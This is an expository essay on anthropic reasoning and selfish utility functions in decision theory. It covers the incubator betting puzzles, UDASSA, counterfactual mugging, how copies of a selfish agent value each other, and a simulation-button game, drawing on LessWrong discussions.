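The natural answer is anything up to 99 cents. In 100 tosses with 50 heads, 5,000 people would hear "heads", and it would be true for 4,950 of them. Armstrong thought that his theory agreed. If everyone who hears "heads" buys a ticket, 99 people gain 1 − x on heads and one person loses x on tails. Averaged over all 100 people, this is worth

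½ · 99(1 − x)/100 − ½ · x/100

which is positive below 0.99.

Dai replied that this was a different average from the one in Room 1. The woman there had dropped Room 2 from her sum once she knew she wasn't in it. If she averages only over people she might still be, you should average only over those who heard "heads". On heads, each of these people gains 1 − x, and on tails the only one loses x. The two averages have equal weight, so you should pay at most 50 cents.

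| Whom the selfish person averages over | Limit in Room 1 | Limit on hearing "heads" |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the world | 2/3 | 0.99 |
| Only those she might still be | 1/2 | 0.50 |

Armstrong would have to use a different average in each case to get 1/2 in Room 1 and 0.99 here. The 50-cent limit also means that if the tickets cost 60 cents, the 5,000 people who heard "heads" would all refuse to buy and would miss out on $1,950 between them.

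The same switch can reverse a choice between two acts, as in an example that Manfred and Armstrong discussed. A coordinator tosses a coin and picks deciders at random from ten people, one on heads and nine on tails. If the deciders vote yes, each of them gets $100 on heads or $1,000 on tails. If they vote no, each gets $700 either way. The expected payoff, averaged over all ten people, is $455 for yes and $350 for no. A selfish person would expect the same amounts before the deciders are picked. But a decider who averages only over deciders values yes at $550 and no at $700, so she votes no. Ordinary updating avoids this reversal, because someone who learns that she is a decider should have a credence of 9/10 in tails, which makes yes worth $910.

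More generally, Dai objected that an agent using the narrower average never changes its betting odds unless its evidence rules out a possible world. Hearing "heads" doesn't rule one out, because somebody also hears it when the coin lands tails. In an infinite universe where everything that can happen does happen somewhere, no observation would rule out a possible world, so the agent would never learn anything that affected its bets.

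Armstrong tentatively replied that someone who averages only over those who heard "heads" must also take into account that hearing it is much more likely on heads. This restores the right price if one uses the chance that a particular person hears "heads", which is 99% if it is true and 1% if it is false. It doesn't work with the chance that somebody hears it, which is 100% either way. Calculating the chance for a particular person requires counting the people who heard "tails", even though you know you aren't one of them and don't care what they win. If you leave them out, hearing "heads" seems equally likely whether or not it is true.

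If the woman in Room 1 likewise still counts Room 2 when she averages, her chance of hearing "Room 1" is 1 on heads and 1/2 on tails. She will then pay up to 2/3, and her price no longer changes when she hears the news. That doesn't make 2/3 correct, because adding up the gains in the incubator instead of averaging them gives her a limit of 1/2 both before and after the news. Adding and averaging lead to the same choice for Dai's 100 people, who all exist however the coin lands. Their case counts strongly against averaging only over the people one might still be, but it doesn't rule out either 1/2 or 2/3.

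### Weighting people by the length of their description

Dai suggested that a better approach to selfish preferences might be UDASSA, short for "universal distribution plus absolute self-selection assumption". According to the wiki page *UDASSA*, he was the first to propose it, on the everything-list mailing list.

The universal distribution assigns a weight to every pattern of information. *Summary of UDASSA* explains that this weight is the probability that a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, will output the pattern when given a random program. Each extra bit in a program halves the chance that a random string of bits will match it, so a pattern whose shortest program has n bits has a weight of roughly (1/2)ⁿ. Under the absolute self-selection assumption, observers should treat their present moment of experience as a random draw from all such moments,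 using these weights.

*Summary of UDASSA* conjectures that most of the weight of observers like us comes from programs with two parts, one that generates a universe and one that picks out the observer in it. A person's weight would then depend on how simple their universe is and how short a description can pick them out in it.

Suppose the heads and tails worlds are equally simple, and picking out each of the three possible women in the incubator takes the same number of bits. Then each woman has a weight of 1/3, so a selfish woman behaves like a thirder and pays up to 1/2 both before and after she learns her room. In the 100-person case, those who correctly hear "heads" have 99 times the weight of the one who hears it by mistake, so the price is 0.99. These answers fit Dai's description of UDASSA as closer to the self-indication assumption.

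But the address might be longer on tails. On heads, "the only person there" is enough to find her, while on tails the program might need another bit to specify which room. Each woman in the tails world would then have half the weight of the woman in the heads world. These are the halfer's numbers, and they give a price of 2/3 both before and after. So under UDASSA her price doesn't change with either kind of address, but what that price is may depend on a single bit.

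Any fixed set of weights over the possible women would also keep her price steady, as long as her only change was to cross out the women she learned she wasn't. But weights based on description length have the advantage of still working in an infinite universe, where equal positive weights for infinitely many people can't add up to one. The universal distribution gives smaller and smaller weights to people who are harder to specify, so the total stays finite. An agent can then compare the total weight of the people who hear "heads" when it is true with the total weight of those who hear it when it is false, even if both groups exist somewhere.

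Dai had already raised serious objections to the theory in 2007, in messages he later reposted as *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”*. One is that there are infinitely many universal Turing machines, each with its own distribution, and he saw no reason to prefer any of them. *Summary of UDASSA* points out that switching machines changes the weights by at most a constant factor. That may be good enough for predicting a long series of observations, but in Room 1 a factor of two changes the price from 1/2 to 2/3.

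In another of these messages, a mad scientist uploads you into a computer and throws a fair ten-sided die. If it lands on 0, he makes 90 more copies of you. You must then guess whether it landed on 0, and if you are right he will support your family. There are 91 copies of you if it did, and one copy in each of the nine other outcomes, so the self-selection assumption puts the probability of a 0 at 0.91. Dai would still guess "no", because the scientist would then support his family in nine of the ten outcomes. A commenter doubted that UDASSA implied 0.91, since it takes about six and a half extra bits to say which copy you are, which would bring the probability back to about 0.1. *Summary of UDASSA*, however, says that making more copies of something increases its weight.

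This case doesn't count against using UDASSA for the woman in Room 1, because she cares about what she herself receives, whereas the uploaded person cares about his family, who gain once however many copies of him guess correctly. It does show that the weight of one's own experience isn't always the right weight for one's choices. Dai concluded that choices should depend on the weight of the outcomes one cares about, and that this weight could express how much one cares about them. He eventually gave up UDASSA in favour of updateless decision theory.

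When Dai recommended UDASSA to Armstrong, he said he still didn't know how to deal with copying or death. The theory gives each moment of experience a weight, but it doesn't specify which later moments belong to the same person. *Summary of UDASSA* also leaves open whether one is first one pattern of information and then another. The question doesn't arise in Room 1, where the same woman buys a coupon and collects the money. But suppose a machine copies a man, and an hour later it copies the copy. Three people now have equal claims to his memories. He might have expected a 1/2 chance of remaining the original, because the first copying gave him an even chance, or a 1/3 chance, because he could end up as any of the three. UDASSA can give all three equal weight without settling what he should expect.

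Death raises a similar problem, which Dai linked to "quantum immortality", the idea that if every possible outcome of a quantum event occurs in some branch of the universe, a person should always expect to find himself in a branch where he survives. Suppose a selfish man has an even chance of dying tonight. His possible experiences tomorrow then have half the weight they would have if he were sure to live. He could treat the missing half as a loss, or rescale the remaining half to full weight and consider only how well things go in the branches where he wakes up. In the second case, he would accept a gamble that kills him half the time and otherwise makes him slightly richer.

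## One unit for me or two for my copy: designs for a selfish agent

A machine is about to copy a selfish woman. Afterwards, one of her two successors will have to choose between 1 unit of pleasure for herself and 2 units for the other. Wei Dai described this case in the discussion under *Where do selfish values come from?*

Suppose the woman gives each successor equal weight. Before the copying, the two plans are worth

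take the 1: ½ · 1 + ½ · 0 = 0.5

give the 2: ½ · 0 + ½ · 2 = 1

so she wants the chooser to give. But the chooser counts only her own pleasure, which is 1 if she takes and 0 if she gives, so she will take. The woman can see this coming. She would sacrifice up to half a unit beforehand to become an agent whose successor would give.

This case involves no coin toss, so halfers and thirders don't disagree about it, and adding up the successors' pleasure ranks the plans the same way as averaging it. Ordinary updating doesn't help either. In Room 1, a selfish woman could keep her price steady by ignoring the women she learned she wasn't, because the coupon affected only the woman who bought it. Here the 2 units go to the other copy, so if the chooser ignores that copy, she also ignores the 2 units.

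The conflict requires the woman to care about both successors. If she gives the chooser weight w, taking is worth w to her and giving is worth 2(1 − w), so she prefers giving only when w is below 2/3. If she cared only about her present body and knew that the chooser would have it, she would want the chooser to take, and the chooser would agree. The conflict also disappears if she isn't selfish. Paul Christiano, who discussed similar cases in 2022, would pay $1 to give a copy of himself $2 if both meant to spend the money on improving the world, because the copy could spend it just as well.

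### Counterfactual mugging

Dai's post had tested selfish agents with a different problem, counterfactual mugging. He offered the copying case after a commenter doubted that the mugging had a right answer and asked whether it was the only objection.

Vladimir Nesov posed the mugging in *Counterfactual Mugging*. After a coin toss, the agent must decide whether to hand over $100. If the coin had landed the other way, the agent could have received $10,000, but only if it would hand over the $100 in the present case. The case for paying gives each result a probability of 1/2, and *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* asks where those probabilities come from, since the coin has already landed.

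In both problems, one version of an agent can give something up so that another version gains more. In the mugging, the version that gains belongs to a branch that didn't happen, so someone who refuses can say that nobody is worse off. The chooser can't say this, because the other copy exists.

Unselfish agents can fail the mugging too. Suppose the money would go to charity. An altruist who updates on the result of the toss will keep the $100 for the charity because the $10,000 is now out of reach, even though before the toss she would have wanted to commit to paying. But if she has to choose between 1 unit for herself and 2 for her copy, she gives her copy the 2 units, as she would have planned. A commenter on Dai's later work said more generally that even non-indexical values aren't reflectively consistent in an agent that updates. The copying case is a better test of selfishness because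 an altruist passes it whether or not she updates.

In another discussion, someone asked what was wrong with an agent that didn't care about its counterfactual selves. The answer was a symmetrical mugging, in which the predictor asks for $100 however the coin lands, then pays $10,000 if the agent would have handed over the money after the opposite result. Whichever way the coin lands, an agent that doesn't care about its counterfactual selves refuses and gets nothing, while one that does care ends up with $9,900. This shows that the first agent's values can cost it money in every branch, including the one it lives in, though it doesn't show that those values are contradictory.

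### Utility that depends on perceptions

Dai distinguished three ways to build a selfish agent. One is to make its utility depend on what it perceives, as in AIXI, a theoretical model of an ideal learning agent. AIXI considers every program that could be generating its inputs in response to its actions, discards those that conflict with what it has perceived so far, and gives more weight to shorter programs. It then picks the action with the highest expected reward under the remaining programs. The reward is one of its inputs, so other people's pleasure matters to AIXI only if it affects those inputs.

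A chooser with this design takes the 1 unit, because she will never feel the other copy's 2. Before the copying, she might have gone on to have either copy's perceptions, so she wanted the chooser to give the other copy the 2 units. The design is therefore not reflectively consistent. A commenter thought human selfishness was hardly a mystery, since we are each connected only to our own nervous system and feel only our own pleasures and pains. Dai replied that he had listed this explanation and that it led to problems he didn't know how to solve.

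It is less clear than Dai's post suggests that AIXI would refuse to pay the mugger. One participant simplified AIXI by giving it only two possible environments, one for each result of the toss, each with probability 1/2. Once this simplified AIXI sees the result, it gives the other environment a probability of zero, so paying looks like a pure loss. But AIXI's real hypotheses are programs that generate perceptions, and many programs fit the same result. Another participant pointed out that AIXI's choice depends on how it weights these programs, and that programs which model the mugging properly might also imply that it should pay.

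Someone else suggested that AIXI would pay if it maximised revenue across all its copies in a multiverse, since some of them would see the coin land the other way. The mugger can prevent this by replacing the coin flip with whether a very distant digit of pi is odd or even. The digit is the same in every universe, so no copy would collect the $10,000, but an agent that didn't yet know the digit would still want to commit to paying.

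A literal AIXI may not be able to represent copying. Its hypotheses are all programs that a computer could run, and no computer could run AIXI, so none of its hypotheses can contain AIXI itself. According to one participant, computable versions have a similar problem, because to model themselves they would have to be exponentially larger than they are. The objection from copying therefore applies most clearly to agents that share AIXI's kind of utility function but can understand that a machine is about to duplicate them.

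### Goals that use a name instead of "I"

An agent could instead have a fixed utility function over whole worlds that includes, from the start, a detailed description of the agent. Suppose D is the woman who keeps the original body and D2 is the new one. If the description fits both equally, whichever woman chooses gives the other the 2 units. If it fits only D, then D takes the 1 unit when she is choosing, and D2 gives D the 2 units when she is choosing. The original would have wanted this in both cases, so the design is reflectively consistent with either description.

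An online exchange about another copying problem shows what the second description would mean for the people involved. One participant argued that a goal containing "I" will change its meaning when the agent is copied, so the agent should replace "I" with a specific name. Another gave the example of D, who wants to be king of the universe. Before D steps into a copying machine, he should change his goal from "I am king" to "D is king". His copy will then want D to be king too, and will help him instead of competing with him. But the same participant noted that D might wake up as the copy, D2, having made sure that someone else would be king.

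The woman's choice can show how much this matters. Suppose D and D2 are equally likely to be the chooser.

| Whose pleasure the copies value | Average for D | Average for D2 | Value to the original, if she weights both equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Mine" | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| D's | 1.5 | 0 | 0.75 |
| D's and D2's equally | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the woman is sure she will be D, she should make both copies value D. If she thinks she is equally likely to wake as D2, she should make them value both. Even in that case, naming only D is better than leaving "mine" in the goal, because D2 will then choose 2 units for D over 1 for itself. Naming only D is worse only if she gives D a weight below 1/3. So the worry about waking as D2 is a reason to include D2 in the goal, but not usually a reason to keep "mine".

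A throne is harder to share than pleasure, but D could make both copies want one of them to be king and have them toss a coin to decide which. His chance of being king would then be half the chance that the copies, working together, put one of them on the throne. If fighting each other would reduce that combined chance at all, he does better by preventing the fight.

Dai (2023), in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, listed indexical values first among the problems he thought nobody had definitively solved. Updateless decision theory avoids the problem only because its utility function is defined over worlds and doesn't refer to "I". But humans seem to have indexical values, and he didn't know what they should do about them. Elsewhere that year, he clarified that an updateless agent doesn't have to value all its copies equally. It can give D more weight than D2, as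 long as the weights don't change when it finds out which copy it is.

A commenter on *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* suggested that an agent unsure whether it is the original or a copy could follow the original's interests. If the predictor in counterfactual mugging works by simulating people, this agent would pay, because it might be the simulation and its payment would earn the original $10,000. In the woman's case, following the original's interests amounts to naming D. Another commenter doubted that there was always an original. The first replied that the agent could then follow the interests of the successor the original would have chosen if it had anticipated the situation. But a woman who gives her successors equal weight wouldn't choose between them, so this proposal leads back to naming both.

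Dai thought that humans couldn't have started with this design, because no one is born with a detailed description of themselves in their brain. A commenter answered that a brain could point to the person it is in. He compared this to a stored number that gives the position of some data in a computer's files. The number leads to the same data if someone moves the whole computer, but to different data if someone copies the number onto another machine. This shows how a newborn could be selfish without such a description, but it doesn't help the woman, because her copies would inherit the same pointer, and it would pick out D in one brain and D2 in the other.

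Another commenter looked to child development for an answer. On this account, an infant first forms a concept of a person that applies to itself and to others, then learns concern for each at different rates, depending on how strongly it shares other people's feelings. Most people share them only partly, so they end up somewhat selfish. This may be right about children, but it doesn't settle which copy an adult's self-concern should follow.

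### Utility that narrows with each observation

An agent with Dai's remaining design starts out caring about everyone and stops caring about those who haven't made the same observations as it has (see the discussion of Room 1). When the woman's successors wake in identical rooms, each still cares about both of them. If someone asks them then what the chooser should do, both will say she should give. Then one of them learns that she is the chooser. The other hasn't observed this, so the chooser stops caring about her and takes the 1 unit.

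Christiano thought his own values worked in much the same way. Suppose a machine copies him at 7 a.m. and sends the copies to different cities, and at 8 a.m. a bell rings in only one of the cities. Until then, he doesn't mind which copy stubs his toe. At 8:01, the copy who heard the bell would much rather the other one stubbed his toe. Before the copying, he knew the whole plan and cared about both copies, which counts against saying that he always cared only about himself and has now found out who that is. In his view, it makes no difference whether we say that his preferences changed or that they were always about "the real me" and the meaning of those words changed.

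He stressed that this was a fact about him and not a principle of rationality. Other minds could care about every nearby copy forever and would have no conflict to resolve.

A commenter tried to make the narrowing design consistent by treating selfishness as a goal the agent doesn't fully know yet. Such an agent wouldn't want to freeze its values early, because it would expect to learn more from its observations about the goal it had all along. The commenter concluded that this gave the design a fixed utility function. This approach works if there is one right answer to learn, but the woman's two successors would each learn a different answer in the same world, so neither could have found out what the original's goal was.

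| Design | What the chooser does | Pays the mugger? | Reflectively consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility from perceptions | Takes 1 | No, on Dai's account | No |
| Fixed utility, describing both copies | Gives 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Fixed utility, describing only D | D takes 1, D2 gives 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Utility that narrows | Takes 1 | No | No |

The agents with fixed utility functions pay the mugger because Dai assumes that they choose updatelessly.

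Narrowing can be partial. Dai has considered an agent that cares less, but still somewhat, about a world once it knows that the world isn't real. In the standard mugging, this agent will pay the $100 if it cares a little over 1% as much, since $10,000 is a hundred times $100. If the predictor offered only $101, the agent would have to care more than 99% as much. In the copying case, a chooser who still counts the other's pleasure at more than half its full value will give the other the 2 units. With partial narrowing, the original and the chooser disagree about fewer offers, but they still disagree about some. For example, a chooser who counted the other's pleasure at 60% would refuse to give up 1 unit so that the other could have 1.5, though the original would want her to.

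Dai also considered splitting the utility function into a concern for others that never changes and a concern for oneself that narrows. A person like this could behave as Christiano described, sharing money for good causes with his copies but not wanting to stub his toe for them.

### When duplicates become rivals

So far only one successor has had a choice. Suppose instead that each must choose between taking 1 unit for herself and giving 2 to the other. If both take, they get 1 each, and if both give, they get 2 each. If one takes and the other gives, the taker gets 3 and the giver gets nothing. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each is 1 unit better off taking, whatever the other does, so two causal decision theorists will both take.

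Armstrong used such rivalry to argue that some kinds of selfishness are worse than others by their own standards. His example is a causal decision theorist who values all her future versions but nobody else. Before she is copied, she wants her duplicates to cooperate and value each other. But if each duplicate inherits her utility function unchanged, it will value only its own future versions, and the two will become rivals. So she can preserve what she cares about only by giving her duplicates selfish values that differ from her own.

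He listed three ways to avoid the rivalry: updateless choice, causal decision theory with binding commitments, and a selfish utility function that values all copies equally. He thought these designs would do better in evolution than rivalry would. But he did not think every selfish agent had a reason to adopt one, because someone who valued none of her successors would soon die but wouldn't consider this a failure.

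*Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)* discusses a principle that could be used to criticise the two takers. One argument for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem is that an agent shouldn't choose an act if it knows that some identifiable alternative would leave it better off. The philosopher Arif Ahmed holds that whatever supports this principle also supports a similar one for sequences of choices. Each taker obeys the principle for single acts, but they get 1 unit each when they could have had 2 each. Whether the principle for sequences condemns this depends on whether the two copies count as one agent, which selfish copies would deny.

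The duplicates could also cooperate without caring about each other. If each thinks the other will choose as she does, she expects 2 units if she gives and 1 if she takes, so she gives for her own benefit. This is how an evidential decision theorist would reason. The reasoning fails when only one copy has a choice, because the other copy can't give her anything. In that case, the original can get the chooser to give only by binding her, changing what she values, or making her follow a policy chosen before the copying.

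Another commenter on *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* compared the conflict between copies to hyperbolic discounting, in which a person's preferences reverse as a reward gets closer. Today she might prefer £110 in 31 days to £100 in 30 days, but a month later she will want the £100 at once. The commenter thought both conflicts were disagreements between versions of the same person, which a rational agent should settle by negotiating with itself, and that it would always make sense for such an agent to commit to caring about its copies. That is good advice to the woman before the copying. But once the chooser knows which copy she is, the other copy has nothing to offer her, so the negotiation would have to happen before then or produce an agreement that still binds her.

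### Freezing, rewinding or keeping one's values

Dai suggested that agents with inconsistent selfish values might freeze their current values, restore their earlier ones, or leave their design unchanged.

He expected an AI that judged its design by its own standards to freeze its values, because if they narrow with each observation, it can serve its present values best by adopting a fixed copy of them. If the woman does this before the copying, each successor will still care about both successors, and the chooser will give. Christiano argued more generally that an agent whose values are about to change at random into one of two sets should be willing to give something up to have them change into a suitable mixture of the two instead. For the woman, the suitable mixture is to care equally about both successors. She already does, so she only has to keep her current values.

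The result depends heavily on when she freezes her values. If she waits until she knows that she is the chooser, she will freeze values that exclude the other copy, and she will take the one unit. She will be consistent from then on, and if a machine copies her again, her new successors will give to each other. But the copy she excluded will never get anything from her. Her present values give her a reason to freeze them, but they don't explain why the values she has at this particular moment deserve to last.

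A participant in the discussion of Christiano's cases objected on moral grounds that, if one's successors are really separate agents, locking in one's own values looks like brainwashing other people into agreement. Christiano agreed that an agent should generally respect its successors' values much as it respects other agents'. But he thought this case was unusually clear, because the agent's existing values are a reasonable compromise between the successors it might have. Another participant disagreed about how much of the benefit came from compromise, arguing that successors who are similar enough can already make mutually beneficial trades by reasoning that they will choose alike. On this view, freezing values mostly adds one-way transfers from successors who have an opportunity to help to those who can be helped. The woman's case is such a transfer, since the chooser loses a unit and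 gets nothing back, though both successors' prospects were the same before the copying.

Freezing is also hard for humans because many of our preferences are about what we expect to experience. In 2009, Dai gave the example of someone who will be tortured in an hour but can spend that hour making copies of himself who won't be. Should he make as many as possible, so that he can expect to wake up as one of them? A fixed utility function over worlds must imply an answer, and Dai saw no obvious way to get one from our present preferences.

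Someone who rewinds treats the narrowing as a mistake. If the chooser goes back to the values she had before the copying, she will give. But she has no reason to go back under her present values, which assign nothing to the other copy's pleasure. Dai thought that a human, unlike the AI, might do it anyway, because humans judge themselves by a kind of philosophical reflection and not just by the decision theory they have. One commenter wondered whether people are selfish only because they implicitly assume that other people's experiences are less real than their own. If so, rewinding would be more like correcting a false belief than giving up a preference.

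It is difficult to say how far back the chooser should go. She might stop at the moment before the copying, but her values had already narrowed by then, and Dai noted that if she undoes all of that narrowing, she will no longer be selfish. Christiano saw no particular reason to undo the earlier changes. He thought the usual moral and decision-theoretic arguments were enough to make someone quite altruistic towards her copies anyway.

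Rewinding also assumes that the wider values once existed. They did if humans began with the narrowing design. But a commenter on *Where do selfish values come from?* sketched another possibility, an Armstrong-style evolutionary explanation. Agents start with random preferences and can spend effort on their own survival or on others'. After a few generations, most survivors will be agents that help themselves, because small groups whose members help each other tend to break up as members die. If selfishness arose this way, a person may have been selfish from the start, with no earlier concern for everyone to return to.

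The remaining option is to keep the inconsistent design. Dai suggested that people might value a way of making decisions that isn't too alien to them. *Against dynamic consistency*, by DiGiovanni, offers a more principled defence based on Hedden's time-slice rationality, which holds that a person at different times is not a single decision-maker. On this view, the chooser isn't irrational to take the 1 unit, because she doesn't have to carry out the original's plan. Christiano similarly imagined a creature that on Monday wants to create beauty and on Tuesday wants to create joy. On Monday it has good reason to try to prevent the change, but on Tuesday merely having been a different creature gives it no reason to make anything beautiful.

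This defends the chooser but doesn't help the woman before the copying, who wants to change her design whatever she thinks she owes her past self. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* notes that inconsistency may be inevitable in someone so fragmented over time that she has no large, continuing concerns. It is more puzzling in someone who has such concerns and serves them badly. The woman is the second kind of person until she learns which copy she is.

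Dai also proposed in 2009 that someone could keep her own design and change only her copy's. The copy would switch to updateless choice before it started running, and she would give it most of her resources and live under its protection. When she was the chooser, she would take 1 unit for herself, and when the copy was the chooser, it would give her 2. She would get 1.5 units on average and the copy would get nothing, the same result as if they had both valued D by name. This arrangement works very well for her if she is certain that she won't wake up as the copy.

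## The simulation button: a choice that decides how many copies there are

In the copying case, there were going to be two women whatever the chooser did. *Simulation argument meets decision theory*, by the LessWrong user pallas, describes a game in which the choice determines how many copies there are.

A woman stands in front of a computer with two buttons, "sim" and "not sim". If she presses "sim", she gets a utility of 1 and the computer simulates 1,000 identical copies of her. If she presses "not sim", she gets 0.9 and the computer makes no copies. Each copy faces a computer that looks the same but doesn't run any simulations. A copy gets 0.2 for pressing "sim" and 0.1 for pressing "not sim". The woman and her copies all know these rules, but none of them can tell whether she is the original. They think alike, so they will all press the same button, and each cares only about her own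 utility.

Suppose the woman has a credence of s that she is a simulation. The buttons are then worth

sim: (1 − s) · 1 + s · 0.2 = 1 − 0.8s

not sim: (1 − s) · 0.9 + s · 0.1 = 0.9 − 0.8s

so "sim" is better by 0.1 whatever s is. Some commenters thought this settled the matter, since she doesn't need to know who she is to see that "sim" pays her more.

One commenter replied that s depends on which button you press. If you are going to press "not sim", there are no simulations, so you must be the original and will leave with 0.9. If you are going to press "sim", there are 1,001 people in your position and only one is the original, so you can expect (1 + 1,000 · 0.2)/1,001, or about 0.201. Halfers and thirders agree on this figure because there is no coin toss and each button leads to only one possible world.

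Another commenter worried that this reasoning was circular. The value of each button depends on how likely you are to be a simulation, which depends on the button you will press, which depends on the values. The solution was to evaluate each button separately. You assume you press "sim", work out how likely that makes you to be a simulation, and use that to work out what you would expect to get. You then do the same for "not sim" and compare the results.

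A selfish woman who calculates like this judges the two policies by the average payoff of everyone who exists, even though she doesn't care about anyone else. Someone could instead judge them by what the original gets, or by the sum of all the payoffs.

| What counts | "Sim" | "Not sim" | Better button |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original's payoff | 1 | 0.9 | "Sim" |
| The sum of the payoffs | 201 | 0.9 | "Sim" |
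| The average payoff | 0.201 | 0.9 | "Not sim" |

### Better for everyone, worse on average

To one commenter, preferring "not sim" felt like falling for Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within each of several groups reverses when the groups are combined. For example, a treatment can work better than another on both mild and severe cases but have a lower success rate overall, because doctors mostly use it on severe ones. Similarly, "sim" gives more to both originals and copies, but nearly everyone who presses it is a copy.

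The average falls only because there are more people. The original goes from 0.9 to 1, but 1,000 people with 0.2 each join her. Even a single copy would lower the average, since the average of 1 and 0.2 is 0.6.

pallas compared the game to Newcomb's problem, where taking both boxes also looks better whatever the predictor has done. In both cases, one's choice is evidence about the situation one is already in. But someone who takes both boxes usually leaves with $1,000 when she could have had $1,000,000. In pallas's game, no original gains by pressing "not sim", and the copies would not have existed if the original had pressed it. Nobody is worse off under "sim" unless a copy's life is worse than no life at all.

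Another commenter similarly compared pressing "sim" to erasing the best evidence for global warming from everyone's memory. People would then expect less of a catastrophe, but a catastrophe would be just as likely. Pressing "sim" lowers what the woman can expect to get by making her unsure who she is, but the original still gets more.

pallas also asked what happens if the computer waits a year before running the simulation. By the reasoning that favours "not sim", a woman who presses "sim" should be almost certain that it is already next year. She would seem to be choosing the date. In fact, her choice affects only how many people will ever stand at the computer wondering what year it is.

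A third commenter had been considering a real plan of this sort, in which we commit to simulating our ancestors and giving them a pleasant afterlife when they appear to die. That might make it more likely that we will have one too. Others replied that this was like destroying the evidence about the climate, and that recreating so much suffering would be cruel.

The plan also assumes that the more simulations there are, the more likely we are to be in one. Thomas (2021), in *Simulation Expectation*, argues that he is much more likely to live in a simulation than at the ground level of reality, but urges caution about assuming that actually finding many simulations would raise those odds. The assumption is easier to defend in pallas's game, where the rules make the copies' situation indistinguishable from the original's.

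Two commenters thought the game would be more interesting if the copies' payoffs were reversed, so that they got 0.1 for "sim" and 0.2 for "not sim". The woman should then press "sim" only if her credence that she is a simulation is below 1/2. If she expects to press "sim", she is almost certainly a copy and should press "not sim". If she expects to press "not sim", she must be the original and should press "sim".

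If she follows causal decision theory, she can settle only on a random choice that leaves her credence that she is a simulation at exactly 1/2. If everyone presses "sim" with probability q, a thirder's credence is 1000q/(1 + 1000q), which is 1/2 when q is 0.1%. A halfer's is q · 1000/1001, which is 1/2 when q is just over 50%. A halfer would therefore press "sim" with about 500 times the probability that a thirder would.

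### The value of not existing

In ordinary decision problems, shifting all of an agent's utilities by the same amount doesn't change what the agent should do. Suppose we subtract 0.5 from every payoff in the original game. The original now gets 0.5 for "sim" and 0.4 for "not sim", and a copy gets −0.3 or −0.4. "Sim" is still better by 0.1 for each of them. Someone who counts only the original still prefers "sim", by 0.5 to 0.4, and someone who averages still prefers "not sim", by 0.4 to about −0.3.

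But the sum for "sim" is now

0.5 + 1,000 · (−0.3) = −299.5

against 0.4 for "not sim", so an agent that adds up the payoffs switches buttons. The change took 0.5 from each person who exists, which comes to 500.5 under "sim" and only 0.5 under "not sim".

When utilities are added up, people who never exist count as zero. An agent that adds must therefore decide what level of utility is exactly as good as not existing, and measure everyone's utility from there. If that level is k on pallas's scale, "sim" is worth 201 − 1001k and "not sim" is worth 0.9 − k, so "sim" is better if k is below 0.2001. The agent will press "sim" if it thinks a copy's life at 0.2 is worth having, or is so slightly bad that the original's extra 0.1 outweighs the harm to all the copies.

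One commenter endorsed "sim", then took it back and asked whether we would still press it if the copies got a horrible punishment instead of a mild reward. Suppose they get −10 for "sim" and −10.1 for "not sim". "Sim" is still better for each person, and someone who counts only the original will still press it. But the woman at the computer can't tell whether she is the original. By pressing "sim", she learns that she is almost certainly one of 1,000 people about to suffer. This makes it harder to argue that she should ignore the copies' payoffs.

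The average doesn't depend on k in this game because the original exists either way. If a choice could leave nobody in existence, that outcome would have no average, so someone who averages would need a value for it too.

The average can also favour "sim" if it includes people outside the game. If there are a million outsiders, each with a utility of 0.1, adding 1,000 people with 0.2 raises the average, so "sim" is better. If each outsider has 0.3, "not sim" is better. With a large enough population, averaging utilities is like summing them with k set to the outsiders' average.

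Another commenter objected to combining the payoffs at all, asking how one would compare 10 paperclips with 2 million lives if the original wanted paperclips and the copies wanted to save lives. The average depends on the scale, as it did for the agent that had forgotten whether it preferred tea or coffee. Multiplying the copies' payoffs by ten would raise the average for "sim" to about 2, above 0.9. The argument that "sim" is better for each person doesn't depend on a common scale, because it involves no comparison between an original's payoff and a copy's.

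### Can utility depend on who one is?

The longest dispute in the thread was about whether the game made sense. A critic said it was contradictory because the women were supposed to be identical but had different utility functions. The critic thought pallas had made utility depend on both the history of the world and who one is in it, when it should depend only on the history.

Someone else answered that the women don't have different utility functions; different things just happen to them. pallas agreed and restated the game with money. The original gets $10 for "sim" or $9 for "not sim", each copy gets $2 or $1, and each woman wants as much money as possible for herself. This puts the payoffs on a common scale, but it doesn't settle the value of not existing, which isn't obviously the same as the value of existing with no money.

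Another participant pointed out that if utility can't depend on identity, a selfish person who doesn't know who she is has incoherent preferences. A critic was willing to accept something like this, and asked what use a utility function was if one couldn't know its value, even in principle, for one's own universe. The woman could know everything about the "sim" world and still not know whether its utility was 1 or 0.2.

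One participant replied that the agent could still use such a function to make decisions. For each policy, she could work out the probability of being each person and take the expected value of their payoffs. The participant added that being able to do the calculation doesn't show that it means anything.

Someone defended the dependence on identity by saying that different agents have different goals. The reply was that this counts identity twice, first by giving each agent its own goals and then by putting "I" inside them. The suggested remedy was to replace "I" with a name, as D considered doing before he stepped into the copying machine. If their goals named the original, all the women would press "sim" so that she could have 1 instead of 0.9.

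But there are other ways to make utility depend only on history. This game has two possible histories, and a utility function has to give each a number. The original's payoff, the sum and the average all do this. One commenter proposed that all the women share a function that adds everyone's payoffs, which gives "sim" 201, but could also have proposed the average. So the critic's rule requires the woman to choose an aggregation rule openly, but doesn't determine which one.

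If utility can depend on identity, the "sim" history has 1,001 utilities, one for each person, while the "not sim" history has only one, because the copies don't exist in it. Adding the utilities in each history treats the missing ones as zeros, while averaging leaves them out. The dispute about what utility depends on therefore leads back to the question of how to value not existing.

*In defense of anthropically updating EDT* restricts the use of "I" in beliefs in a similar way. It describes a possible world using only objective facts, such as that somebody in it is writing a certain post, and uses "I" only in the evidence. The critic wanted to keep "I" out of the utilities too.

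A participant in another discussion suggested identifying the agent with the algorithm that all its instances run, rather than with any one instance. In his example, copies in rooms numbered 1 to 5 each write an integer on a blackboard, and a room is occupied only if its number is within one of that integer. If the copies write 3, rooms 2, 3 and 4 are occupied, and if they write 1, only rooms 1 and 2 are. The algorithm determines which rooms are occupied, though it would be strange to say that the person in room 4 decided to exist. In pallas's game, the algorithm determines whether it runs once or 1,001 times, but it still needs a utility function to rank those outcomes.

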